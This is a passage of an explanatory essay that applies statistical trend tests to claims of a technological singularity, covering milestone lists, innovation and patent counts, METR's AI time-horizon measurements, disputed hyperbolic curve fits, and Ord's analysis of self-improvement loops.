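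Faster computing also does not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Nordhaus estimated that computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so even rapid progress in computing had little effect on the economy at first. In the 2015 paper, he argued that cheap computing could make economic growth explode only if people could readily substitute information for labour, energy and materials, or if consumers shifted their spending towards information. His tests on US data suggested that such a singularity was not near.

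Of the four milestones on Schmidhuber's computing list, only the one ending with Zuse's computer in 1941 falls near a clear break in measured performance. Nordhaus estimates that inventors and craftsmen built fewer than 100 working machines before 1800, so Schickard's calculator had little effect on how people calculated. Babbage's unbuilt machine had no speed to measure. The acceleration of the mid-1980s came before the Web, and Nordhaus's measure excludes the Web's main contribution, which was to improve how well computers connect to each other.

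## Statistical tests on counts of inventions

Computing speed doesn't show how often breakthroughs happen, so measuring their frequency requires counting dated events. Statisticians have standard methods for testing whether such events come faster over time. Economists who applied these methods to long lists of inventions found that the rate of invention doubled roughly every 70 to 140 years. This is slow exponential growth, which gives no convergence date.

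### A null model for breakthroughs

Random events can look like a pattern, so a test needs a null model, which describes the dates one would expect if there were no acceleration. The usual choice is a Poisson process, in which events happen at a constant average rate and each is independent of the others. If a period brings μ events on average, the probability of exactly *j* events is

P(j) = e^(−μ) μ^j / j!

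If breakthroughs occurred at random at a constant average rate of one per century, 37% of centuries would have none, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more, so the gaps between breakthroughs would be very irregular. Three gaps can fall in six orders of length, all equally likely, so Schmidhuber's three gaps would have a one in six chance of running from longest to shortest even if nothing were speeding up.

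The Laplace trend test, which engineers use to check whether a machine is breaking down more often, works with the dates themselves. If the rate is constant, the events are scattered evenly over the period of observation, and their average date should be near the middle. If the rate is rising, the average date should be later. The test statistic is

U = (average date − midpoint) / (T / √(12n)),

where *T* is the length of the period and *n* the number of events. The denominator is the typical distance between the average and the midpoint when only luck is at work. For a long list, *U* follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 by luck one time in twenty. A low value doesn't prove that the rate is constant. As Minitab's *What is a trend test?* explains, it means only that there is not enough evidence to reject a constant rate.

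### Schmidhuber's list under the Laplace test

The period begins with Schickard's calculator in 1623, so the calculator can't also count as an event. The three remaining events are Babbage's work in 1837, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse in 1936, and the Web in 1990. The first two dates are midpoints of Schmidhuber's ranges. The period ends in 2003, when Schmidhuber published the list.

The average date is 1921 and the midpoint of the period is 1813, a difference of 108 years. The denominator is 380/√36, or 63.3 years, so *U* is 1.71. Under a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a value at least this high 4.4% of the time.

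Three events are too few to rely on the normal distribution. For example, *U* cannot exceed 3 when there are three events, but a normal variable can. Expressed as fractions of the period, the three dates add up to 2.353, and the exact probability that three random fractions add up to at least that much is (3 − 2.353)³/6, or 4.5%. The normal approximation happens to be close to this. The more serious problem is that, with so few events, one small decision changes the answer.

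| List and period | Events | U | Chance of a value this high by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, 1623–2003 | 3 | 1.71 | 4.5% |
| Period ends with the Web in 1990 | 2 | 1.07 | 16% |
| Period extended to 2026, no new event | 3 | 1.44 | 8.0% |
| Extended to 2026, ChatGPT (2022) added | 4 | 2.09 | 1.6% |
| 1623–2003, transistor (1948) and integrated circuit (1958) added | 5 | 2.46 | 0.5% |

The list is at best weak evidence of acceleration, and it gets weaker with every year that passes without a new milestone. Whether any such years have passed depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a milestone.

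The list in the bottom row gives the strongest evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't converge, because its gaps get longer after 1948. The Laplace test detects whether events crowd towards the end of a period, but not which curve they follow. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* makes a similar point about machines that break down less and less often, noting that infinitely many models describe a changing rate, while only one describes a constant rate.

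One way to choose among curves is to compare their likelihoods, or how probable each curve makes the actual dates. The table shows these likelihoods for Schmidhuber's original list, with the likelihood of a constant rate set at 1. The last column applies the penalty from the Bayesian information criterion, which for three events divides the likelihood by √3 for each extra adjustable number.

| Curve for the milestone rate | Adjustable numbers | Likelihood | After penalty |
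|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential (doubles every 60 years) | 2 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Hyperbola (converges in 2024) | 2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

An ordinary exponential fits Schmidhuber's own list slightly better than a hyperbola. The difference is far too small to matter and certainly isn't evidence for convergence. The comparison doesn't take into account how regularly the gaps halve, because it treats the exact dates as random under all three curves.

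### Basic innovations and the missing waves

Economists have had a similar argument about long waves in the economy. In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratiev proposed that economies rise and fall in waves of about fifty years. Later writers, citing Joseph Schumpeter, explained the waves by clusters of "basic" innovations, which open up new industries. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch claimed to have found such clusters in lists of dated innovations.

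Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, explains why these lists were unreliable. There is no obvious objective way to identify a radical innovation, so most authors used expert opinion, and the dates are often disputed. Mensch took much of his data from a book that was not meant to be a representative sample and dealt more with inventions than innovations. Another economist, Alfred Kleinknecht, merged several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared in more than one of them.

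Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built a new series and tested it properly. They merged two earlier lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed. The result covers the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. They analysed it with Poisson regression, which keeps the Poisson formula but lets the expected number μ change over time:

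ln μ = a + bt + ct².

If *c* is zero, the rate grows exponentially by about 100*b* percent a year.

Silverberg reports a growth rate of between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the series. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, estimated 1.05% from the merged series. At that rate, the expected number of innovations rises from about 0.3 a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976, ignoring the cycles they also fitted.

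This growth is clear, but its size doesn't rule out a hyperbola. A hyperbola that converges in 2040 would rise 4.3-fold between 1764 and 1976, which is within the range of the exponential estimates, about threefold to ninefold. An exponential grows at a constant rate, though, while this hyperbola's growth rate rises from 0.4% a year to 1.6% over the period. Silverberg and Verspagen found that a curve with the *t*² term fits better than steady growth, so the growth rate changed. But such a curve never becomes infinite, whether its growth speeds up or slows down.

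They also found that innovations are more bunched than a Poisson process allows. In a Poisson process the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. When the variance is larger, statisticians call the counts overdispersed and often use the negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate itself varies at random from year to year:

variance = μ + αμ².

With μ = 3 and α = 0.2, for example, the variance is 4.8 instead of 3. The extra variance matters for the Laplace test, because a random bunch of events near the end of a period can look like a trend.

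Silverberg and Verspagen then looked for regularity in the bunching, but found no fixed period between clusters and no sign that one cluster sets off another. *Breaking the Waves* concludes that the data support only the weakest form of clustering, overdispersion, and that advocates of innovation-driven long waves overstated the evidence.

De Groot and Franses nevertheless reported five cycles in the same data, lasting 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, and noted that these lengths are close to the Fibonacci numbers 5, 13, 21, 34 and 55. They ran 66 regressions, one for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, and kept the lengths that fitted best. Even then, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in the combined model, and the usual significance levels don't account for the search. Searching this way carries the same risk as trying halves, thirds, quarters and fifths on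 the history of the universe and keeping the one that works.

Silverberg (2005) suggests in *When is a Wave a Wave?* that such cycles arise because many economic and political series fluctuate on every time scale, with larger swings over longer periods. The strongest apparent cycle in a record of length *T* will then last about *T*/2. Economists with 100 to 150 years of data therefore found waves of 50 to 60 years, and political scientists with 500 years of data found longer ones. Researchers have also arranged their cycles in a series with roughly doubling periods of 30, 60, 120 and 250 years. Schmidhuber's gaps also double going back in time.

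The innovation counts seem to measure something real. Silverberg and a colleague found that they predict productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, which is about how long a new technology takes to spread.

### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, did without expert lists. They used the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, and looked for patents that differ from what came before and resemble what came after. The method has five steps:

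1. Count how often each term appears in a patent, relative to the patent's length.
2. Give more weight to terms that few earlier patents contain. "Alternating current" was rare when Nikola Tesla patented an electric motor in 1888, so it counts heavily there even though tens of thousands of later patents use it.
3. Compare patents in pairs and give each pair a similarity score, from 0 for no terms in common to 1 for the same terms in the same proportions.
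4. Add up a patent's similarity to all patents filed in the next ten years, and divide by the total for the previous five years.
5. Subtract the average score of patents issued in the same year, because language and the number of patents change over time. The top 10% of all the adjusted scores are breakthroughs.

Tesla's motor scores highly because later patents resemble it and earlier ones don't. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system resembles both earlier and later patents, so it scores lower.

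Breakthroughs per head of the US population came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935 and from 1985 onwards. The waves began 50 and then 65 years apart, so the gaps between them didn't shrink, but two gaps are only weak evidence.

Kelly and colleagues also date breakthroughs in computing. Robert Noyce's 1961 microchip patent is among the most important in their collection. High-scoring patents from firms such as IBM and Xerox follow in the 1970s, and patents for computer networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Breakthroughs in computers and electronic products peak after the early 1990s. Schmidhuber treated most of these decades as routine progress between two milestones, but the patent index, which was built independently of his argument, shows major advances in them. However, the index can't count Gödel's theorem, Turing's theoretical machine or the World Wide Web, because nobody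 patented them.

Two findings support taking the index seriously. When it rises by one standard deviation, US productivity grows 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. Kelly and colleagues also collected about 250 patents that online sources list as historically significant, and their method ranked these at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th for citation counts. But the method makes some bad mistakes, such as placing pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

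Its breakthroughs are also much smaller events than the milestones on Schmidhuber's list, since they make up a tenth of nine million patents, or 900,000. Because breakthroughs are a share of all patents, their number also depends on how much people patent. Patents per person were flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped until 1980 and then rose sharply, so some of the wave since 1985 may reflect a greater tendency to patent, especially software. The wave of 1920–1935 does not appear in the plain patent count, which suggests that the text of the patents adds information.

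The exact timing could change if the patents were read more accurately. Kelly and colleagues describe scanning errors in the older documents in their online appendix, and garbled words make patents look less alike. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that modern language models match human judgements of patent similarity much better than methods based on word counts.

### A list that seems to show decline

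In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, used a much longer list than Schmidhuber's and reached the opposite conclusion. He took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the result peaks in 1873. Huebner inferred that technology was approaching an economic limit and had reached 85% of it by 2004, and that it would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

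The decline in Huebner's rate comes from dividing by population. The table uses his fitted formula with standard population estimates, and the last column multiplies the rate by the population to recover the number of events.

| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 33 |
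| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. The timing claim is about the number of events per year, not per person, and on his curve that number roughly doubled between 1873 and 1980. This is growth of about 0.6% a year, within the range Silverberg reported for basic innovations.

The growth is also slower than it would be if events were converging on a singularity. A hyperbola that converges in 2040 would have 4.2 times as many events per year in 2000 as in 1873, while Huebner's curve has 1.7 times as many. The drop after 1980 is less reliable, because a bell curve always falls after its peak and the editors of a reference book may not yet know which recent events will matter.

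Dividing the number of inventions by population measures how productive the average person is, not total output. World population is an awkward denominator even for that purpose because, as Huebner concedes, much of its growth took place in poor countries that contributed little to technology. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, described the decline as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations, which can happen while their number rises.

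To get around the problem, Huebner also counted patents issued to US residents per head of the US population. This rate peaked in 1916 and then declined. In *Creative Accounting*, Bailey (2005) objected that the list of events was subjective and pointed out that the patent rate had climbed back to 75% of its peak by 1999. The jump in patenting that Kelly and colleagues found after 1980 is also evidence of a recovery.

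Other critics accepted that innovation might look slower but disagreed about the reason. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Arthur, 2005), a repost of a New Scientist article, reports the futurist John Smart's argument that innovation was moving "under the hood", inside machines where people don't notice it. Huebner answered that if chroniclers of technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor. That would define importance by what chroniclers notice, which is a problem if their attention is biased. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) quotes the same article on Modis, whose bell curve put him between Huebner and the believers in a singularity.

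### How much hindsight remains

The Laplace test and Poisson regression do not correct for a biased list. Both take the dates as given, so evidence that the listed inventions became more frequent over time does not establish that the actual pace of invention increased.

Forgetting could explain all of the acceleration in the basic-innovation series. The two lists behind it date from 1982 and 1983. Under the gentler version of the memory-allocation rule from the section on remembering, experts remember a share 30/(30 + *a*) of the innovations that are *a* years old. If innovations came at a constant rate, the listed rate would then rise about sevenfold between 1764 and 1976, which is within the range of the regression estimates. The strict version, with shares proportional to 1/*a*, would produce a 36-fold rise, far more than the lists show. Experts working from reference books probably forget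 less than either formula implies, but nobody has measured how much less.

Patents suffer much less from forgetting, because each one was filed at the time and its text hasn't changed since. Hindsight can still enter through the score used to rate a patent's importance. Citation counts, for example, can be badly misleading because the patent office didn't record citations consistently until 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had only ten by 2018. An index based on ten years of citations shows almost no innovation before the 1940s and a huge amount after 1980, which gives a false impression of sharp acceleration.

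Kelly and colleagues avoid this by judging every patent, whether from 1880 or 1990, on the ten years after its filing. This method undervalues inventions that took longer to have an effect. Their validation also reintroduces some hindsight, because the 250 famous patents are those people remember today.

Recent inventions create the opposite problem from forgetting, because they have had little time to prove influential. If recognition takes 20 years on average, and an unrecognized invention has the same chance of it every year, a list-maker will include 22% of the important inventions that are five years old, 39% of those ten years old and 92% of those fifty years old. Inventions that arrived at a steady rate would then seem to become rarer in the last few decades. De Groot and Franses call this the end effect and list it among the known faults of the innovation data.

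The obvious remedy is to wait before judging milestones, but that works poorly if the milestones converge on a date. Schmidhuber's halving scale puts one in late 2033. If judges waited ten years, they couldn't assess it until 2043, three years after Omega.

### A protocol for a fair test of convergence

Researchers could test the timing claim with methods that already exist, if they settled the details before seeing the results.

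1. **Fix the selection rule first.** The rule might admit every advance in computing that has its own section in at least half of a named set of histories. It must also say how to date an advance, for example by the first working version. Otherwise a list-maker can shift the convergence date by choosing, say, Gödel's theorem over Zuse's machine.

2. **Use judges who don't know the hypothesis.** Some cases will remain doubtful, such as whether the Web and the Internet are one advance or two. Several historians should decide these separately, without knowing that anyone will measure the gaps, and the researchers should publish how often they disagreed.

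3. **Compile lists from different dates.** Histories of computing written around 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 would do. Each list should stop ten or twenty years before its sources were written, to reduce the end effect. The researchers can then check whether the convergence date moves with the date of writing, as the memory-allocation rule predicts.

4. **Compare rival curves, with a penalty for extra parameters.** The candidates should include a constant rate, an exponential, an exponential with one break and a hyperbola, all with an allowance for random clusters. The list has to be long. Suppose events from 1800 to 2000 really follow a hyperbola that converges in 2040. It would take about 460 of them, on average, to favour the hyperbola over the best exponential by 20 to 1. If the list ran to 2026, about 85 would be enough, because the two curves separate mainly in the final years. Those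 are also the years that are hardest to judge.

5. **Hold back recent decades for prediction.** The researchers should fit the curves to events up to 2000 and publish the forecasts before anyone counts the later ones. If the list has 100 events from 1980 to 2000, an exponential growing by 1% a year predicts about 122 for the next twenty years, while a hyperbola converging in 2040 predicts about 171. The judges could make that count in 2030, when even the newest events will have had ten years to prove influential.

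## Hyperbolas fitted to measures of AI capability

Tests of AI models avoid much of the hindsight in milestone lists, because testers usually score a model within months of its release. The scores have grown very fast, and there is decent evidence that the growth has sped up, but nobody has shown that it points to a date for a singularity. A hyperbola once seemed to fit the best-known measure better than an exponential, but only because the comparison used a different fitting method for each curve.

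### METR's time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, and relies on estimates for tasks that lack reliable ones.
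2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^b),

where *d* is the time a person needs, *H* is the horizon and *b* sets the steepness. With a horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limits. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

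The table uses the rounded horizons from METR's chart given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column shows the calculated doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
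| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

A hyperbola would produce a shrinking doubling time. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for GPT-5 is exact, the last doubling time could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months.

Part of the apparent acceleration also came from a change in the set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time for the whole record stayed at about 196 days.

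Some of the speed-up is probably real. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also forecasts that the speed-up will be temporary, with growth slowing again in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

A separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks shows steadier growth. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the best models' horizons rose from 24 minutes in June 2023 to 1.9 hours in June 2024, 11.8 hours in June 2025 and 37.7 hours in February 2026. The doubling times over these three intervals were 5.3, 4.6 and 4.8 months, with no clear trend.

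By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

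Other analysts dispute that growth is even exponential. The position paper *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that the curve's turning point has already passed. METR replies on its own page that it has seen no slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted only to its early part can give wildly different ceilings. Modis's bell curve had the same problem. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves, including accelerating and saturating ones, and concludes that the choice among them depends mostly on prior beliefs.

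### The hyperbola and the error in it

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a user called Valentin2026 posted *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI. The post fitted the formula

H = A / (t_c − t)^q,

where *H* is the time horizon, *t* is the date, *t_c* is the convergence date, and *A* and *q* set the scale and the steepness. A plain hyperbola has *q* equal to 1.

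Valentin2026 judged each curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and METR's figures. With *q* at 1, the error was already a third of the exponential's, and it fell further as *q* rose. The convergence date depended on *q*:

| q | Convergence date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

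Valentin2026 considered 3 the highest plausible exponent, partly because similar exponents in physics tend to be close to 1. Valentin2026 also noted that the date for 3 falls only two days after von Foerster's doomsday.

Another user, gjm, then read the code and found the comparison unfair. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then scored the hyperbola on the horizons.

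Fitting a curve to the horizons themselves, rather than to their logarithms, makes it follow the newest models closely at the expense of the old ones. Suppose two models have horizons of 4 minutes and 2 hours. One curve gives 2 minutes and 2 hours, and another gives 4 minutes and 1 hour. Each is wrong by a factor of two for one model, so on logarithms they are equally good. In minutes, the first curve misses by 2 and the second by 60, so the second has 900 times the squared error. A curve fitted to the horizons therefore has an advantage when it is also scored on them, and the exponential had not been fitted that way.

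When gjm fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with *q* = 2. The exponential also fitted better when gjm fitted both curves to the logarithms. Valentin2026 agreed, and added a correction at the top of the post saying that the idea had no experimental confirmation yet. METR had already compared the curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better.

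The convergence dates are a sign of the problem. The hyperbola's growth rate at any moment is *q* divided by the time left until it converges. The exponential that gjm fitted grows at a rate of 1.84 a year, so a hyperbola that matches it near the latest data converges about *q*/1.84 years later. Raising *q* by 1 should therefore delay convergence by 1/1.84 years, or 198 days. The delays in the table are 181, 193, 195 and 196 days.

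As *q* increases without limit, the hyperbola approaches an exponential and its convergence date moves later without limit. The fit improved steadily as *q* rose, which suggests that a curve closer to an exponential describes the data better. The convergence date depended on the value of *q* at which Valentin2026 stopped.

METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Extended to that date, the hyperbola gives about 10 hours with *q* at 3 and 21 hours with *q* at 2, while gjm's exponential gives just under 6. The hyperbola with *q* at 3 came closest, but all three figures lie within the interval around METR's estimate, and METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime.

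The first three convergence dates have now passed, and the horizon is not infinite. If it were, models would complete tasks of any length at least half the time. Someone could still choose a *q* of 4 or 5, which puts the date in 2027.

### Five series and one peak

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, calculated a date to the millisecond, partly as a joke. The exercise used five series:

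- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI coding assistant
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous 12 months

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each series:

y = k / (t_s − t) + c.

For any trial date *t_s*, one can find the best-fitting *k* and *c* and calculate R². If a series bends towards a finite date, R² should rise to a peak as the trial date approaches that date, and then fall. If the series is straight, R² keeps rising as the trial date moves later, because a hyperbola with a very distant convergence date is almost a straight line over the years that have data. Pedersen counted only series whose R² peaked.

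Only the papers about emergent behaviour had one, on a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four series better. Removing the papers moved the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series did not change it. Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found they were wrong, and the date stayed the same. The Copilot series could not have affected the date because it has only two data points, and the formula has two adjustable numbers for each series once the date is fixed.

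Pedersen concluded that people's excitement about AI was accelerating while the machines improved steadily. The peak test can't establish even the first claim, because it compares a hyperbola with a straight line and never with an exponential. Suppose a count of papers doubles every year, from 1 in year 0 to 32 in year 5. This growth is exponential, so it has no convergence date. Yet R² is 0.992 for a hyperbola that converges in year 6, about 0.998 for year 6.5 and 0.994 for year 7, and it falls towards 0.82 for very distant dates. The series therefore passes the test, which puts a singularity at about year 6.5.

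The release intervals raise the opposite problem. On a converging list, each gap is a fixed share of the time left before the point of convergence, so gaps plotted against the date fall in a straight line to zero. Pedersen inverted the intervals so that shorter ones score higher. Convergence would appear as a rising straight line if Pedersen subtracted the intervals from a fixed number, or as a hyperbola if Pedersen divided one by each interval.

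A curve that rises to infinity is also the wrong shape for MMLU scores, which have to level off because they can't exceed 100%. But the same results can produce a singularity on another scale. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, the average number of questions per mistake is 1/(1 − *p*). This is 10 for a score of 90%, 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%, and it becomes infinite at 100%.

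Suppose a model's test score rises by one percentage point a year and reaches 100% in ten years. With *x* years left, the model gets *x*/100 of the questions wrong, so the number of questions per mistake is 100/*x*. That number follows an exact hyperbola, even though the score rises in a straight line and nothing dramatic happens when it reaches 100%.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he warns that METR's time horizon could behave the same way. An AI with an infinite horizon could handle the kinds of tasks in the benchmark at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might be far better at the same kinds of tasks.

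### The time around the loop

Ord mainly examines what would have to happen for self-improving AI to produce a real singularity. Unlike the milestone lists, this analysis offers a mechanism that could shrink the gaps between milestones to zero, and it shows how demanding the conditions for that mechanism are.

Economists' models of self-improvement often use the growth equation from the first section,

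dA/dt = kA^r,

where *A* is the AI's capability. Any *r* above 1 gives a singularity. Ord replaces the right-hand side with a general function *f*(*A*), which says how fast capability grows when it has reached level *A*. Starting from level A₀, the time needed to reach infinity is then

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A finite integral means a singularity. If *f*(*A*) is *A*², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, *A* still grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so *A* does not reach infinity in a finite time.

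These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If Aₙ is the capability after *n* loops and Tₙ is the length of the *n*th loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), and the total time is T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

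Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite only after infinitely many loops. For that to happen by a definite date, the loop times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. They do if each loop takes half as long as the one before. Loop times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit even though they approach zero. Capability must also grow without bound as the loops continue.

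How much each loop adds matters surprisingly little. The next table compares two invented AIs that both start with a capability of 2. The first squares its capability in every loop, and each loop takes a year. The second adds only 1 in every loop, but each loop takes half as long as the previous one.

| Loop | First AI: finished in year | Capability | Doubling time | Second AI: finished in year | Capability |
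|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 months | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 6 months | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 3 months | 1.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 6.5 weeks | 1.875 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.3 billion | 3.3 weeks | 1.94 | 7 |

The first AI looks far more explosive, but its capability is finite in every year. The second AI's capability becomes infinite at the end of year 2. The first AI's doubling time halves at every step, so an observer who tracked only doubling times would wrongly predict a singularity. This seriously limits what METR's chart could show, even with perfect data.

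In the older example, computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months. This example does satisfy Ord's condition, because faster machines shorten the loop. Ord traces the example to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

Schmidhuber's halving gaps would also satisfy it if a feedback loop of this kind had produced them. But Babbage didn't use Schickard's calculator to design his own machine, and inventing the Web didn't require computers to get better at designing computers. A feedback loop that began recently also can't explain why the gaps were already shrinking in the nineteenth century.

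Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains probably run out soon if the model stays the same. He finds the following course plausible:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
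2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The second stage could resemble a hyperbola for a while. But even if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, there would be no singularity, because capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is finite at any time. The process could still be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

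### Is progress speeding up?

The best evidence for Ord's second stage comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

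METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

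Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain for individuals would be hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company unless something else was slowing the work.

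Even if METR's estimate is right, the index has bent only once. Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly gets about twice as steep around October 2025. The computing records after 1945 show that a trend can steepen once without converging on a singularity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on actual research tasks lasting two to four hours from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these numbers gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on the benchmarks, but it is far shorter than the benchmark horizons. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

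*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, is more sceptical. Using company data, it argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Data from Google also show shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. These findings weaken forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but a few months is too short a period to establish a long-run slowdown.

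None of these figures measures the generation time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer, with a pilot experiment on one step of the loop. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the experiment covered only one task, and it measured people's working time, not the time computers need to train and test a model.

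Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, for which only incomplete information is public. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those dates are too vague to show whether the intervals are shrinking, and developers may have started one model before the previous one could help develop it.
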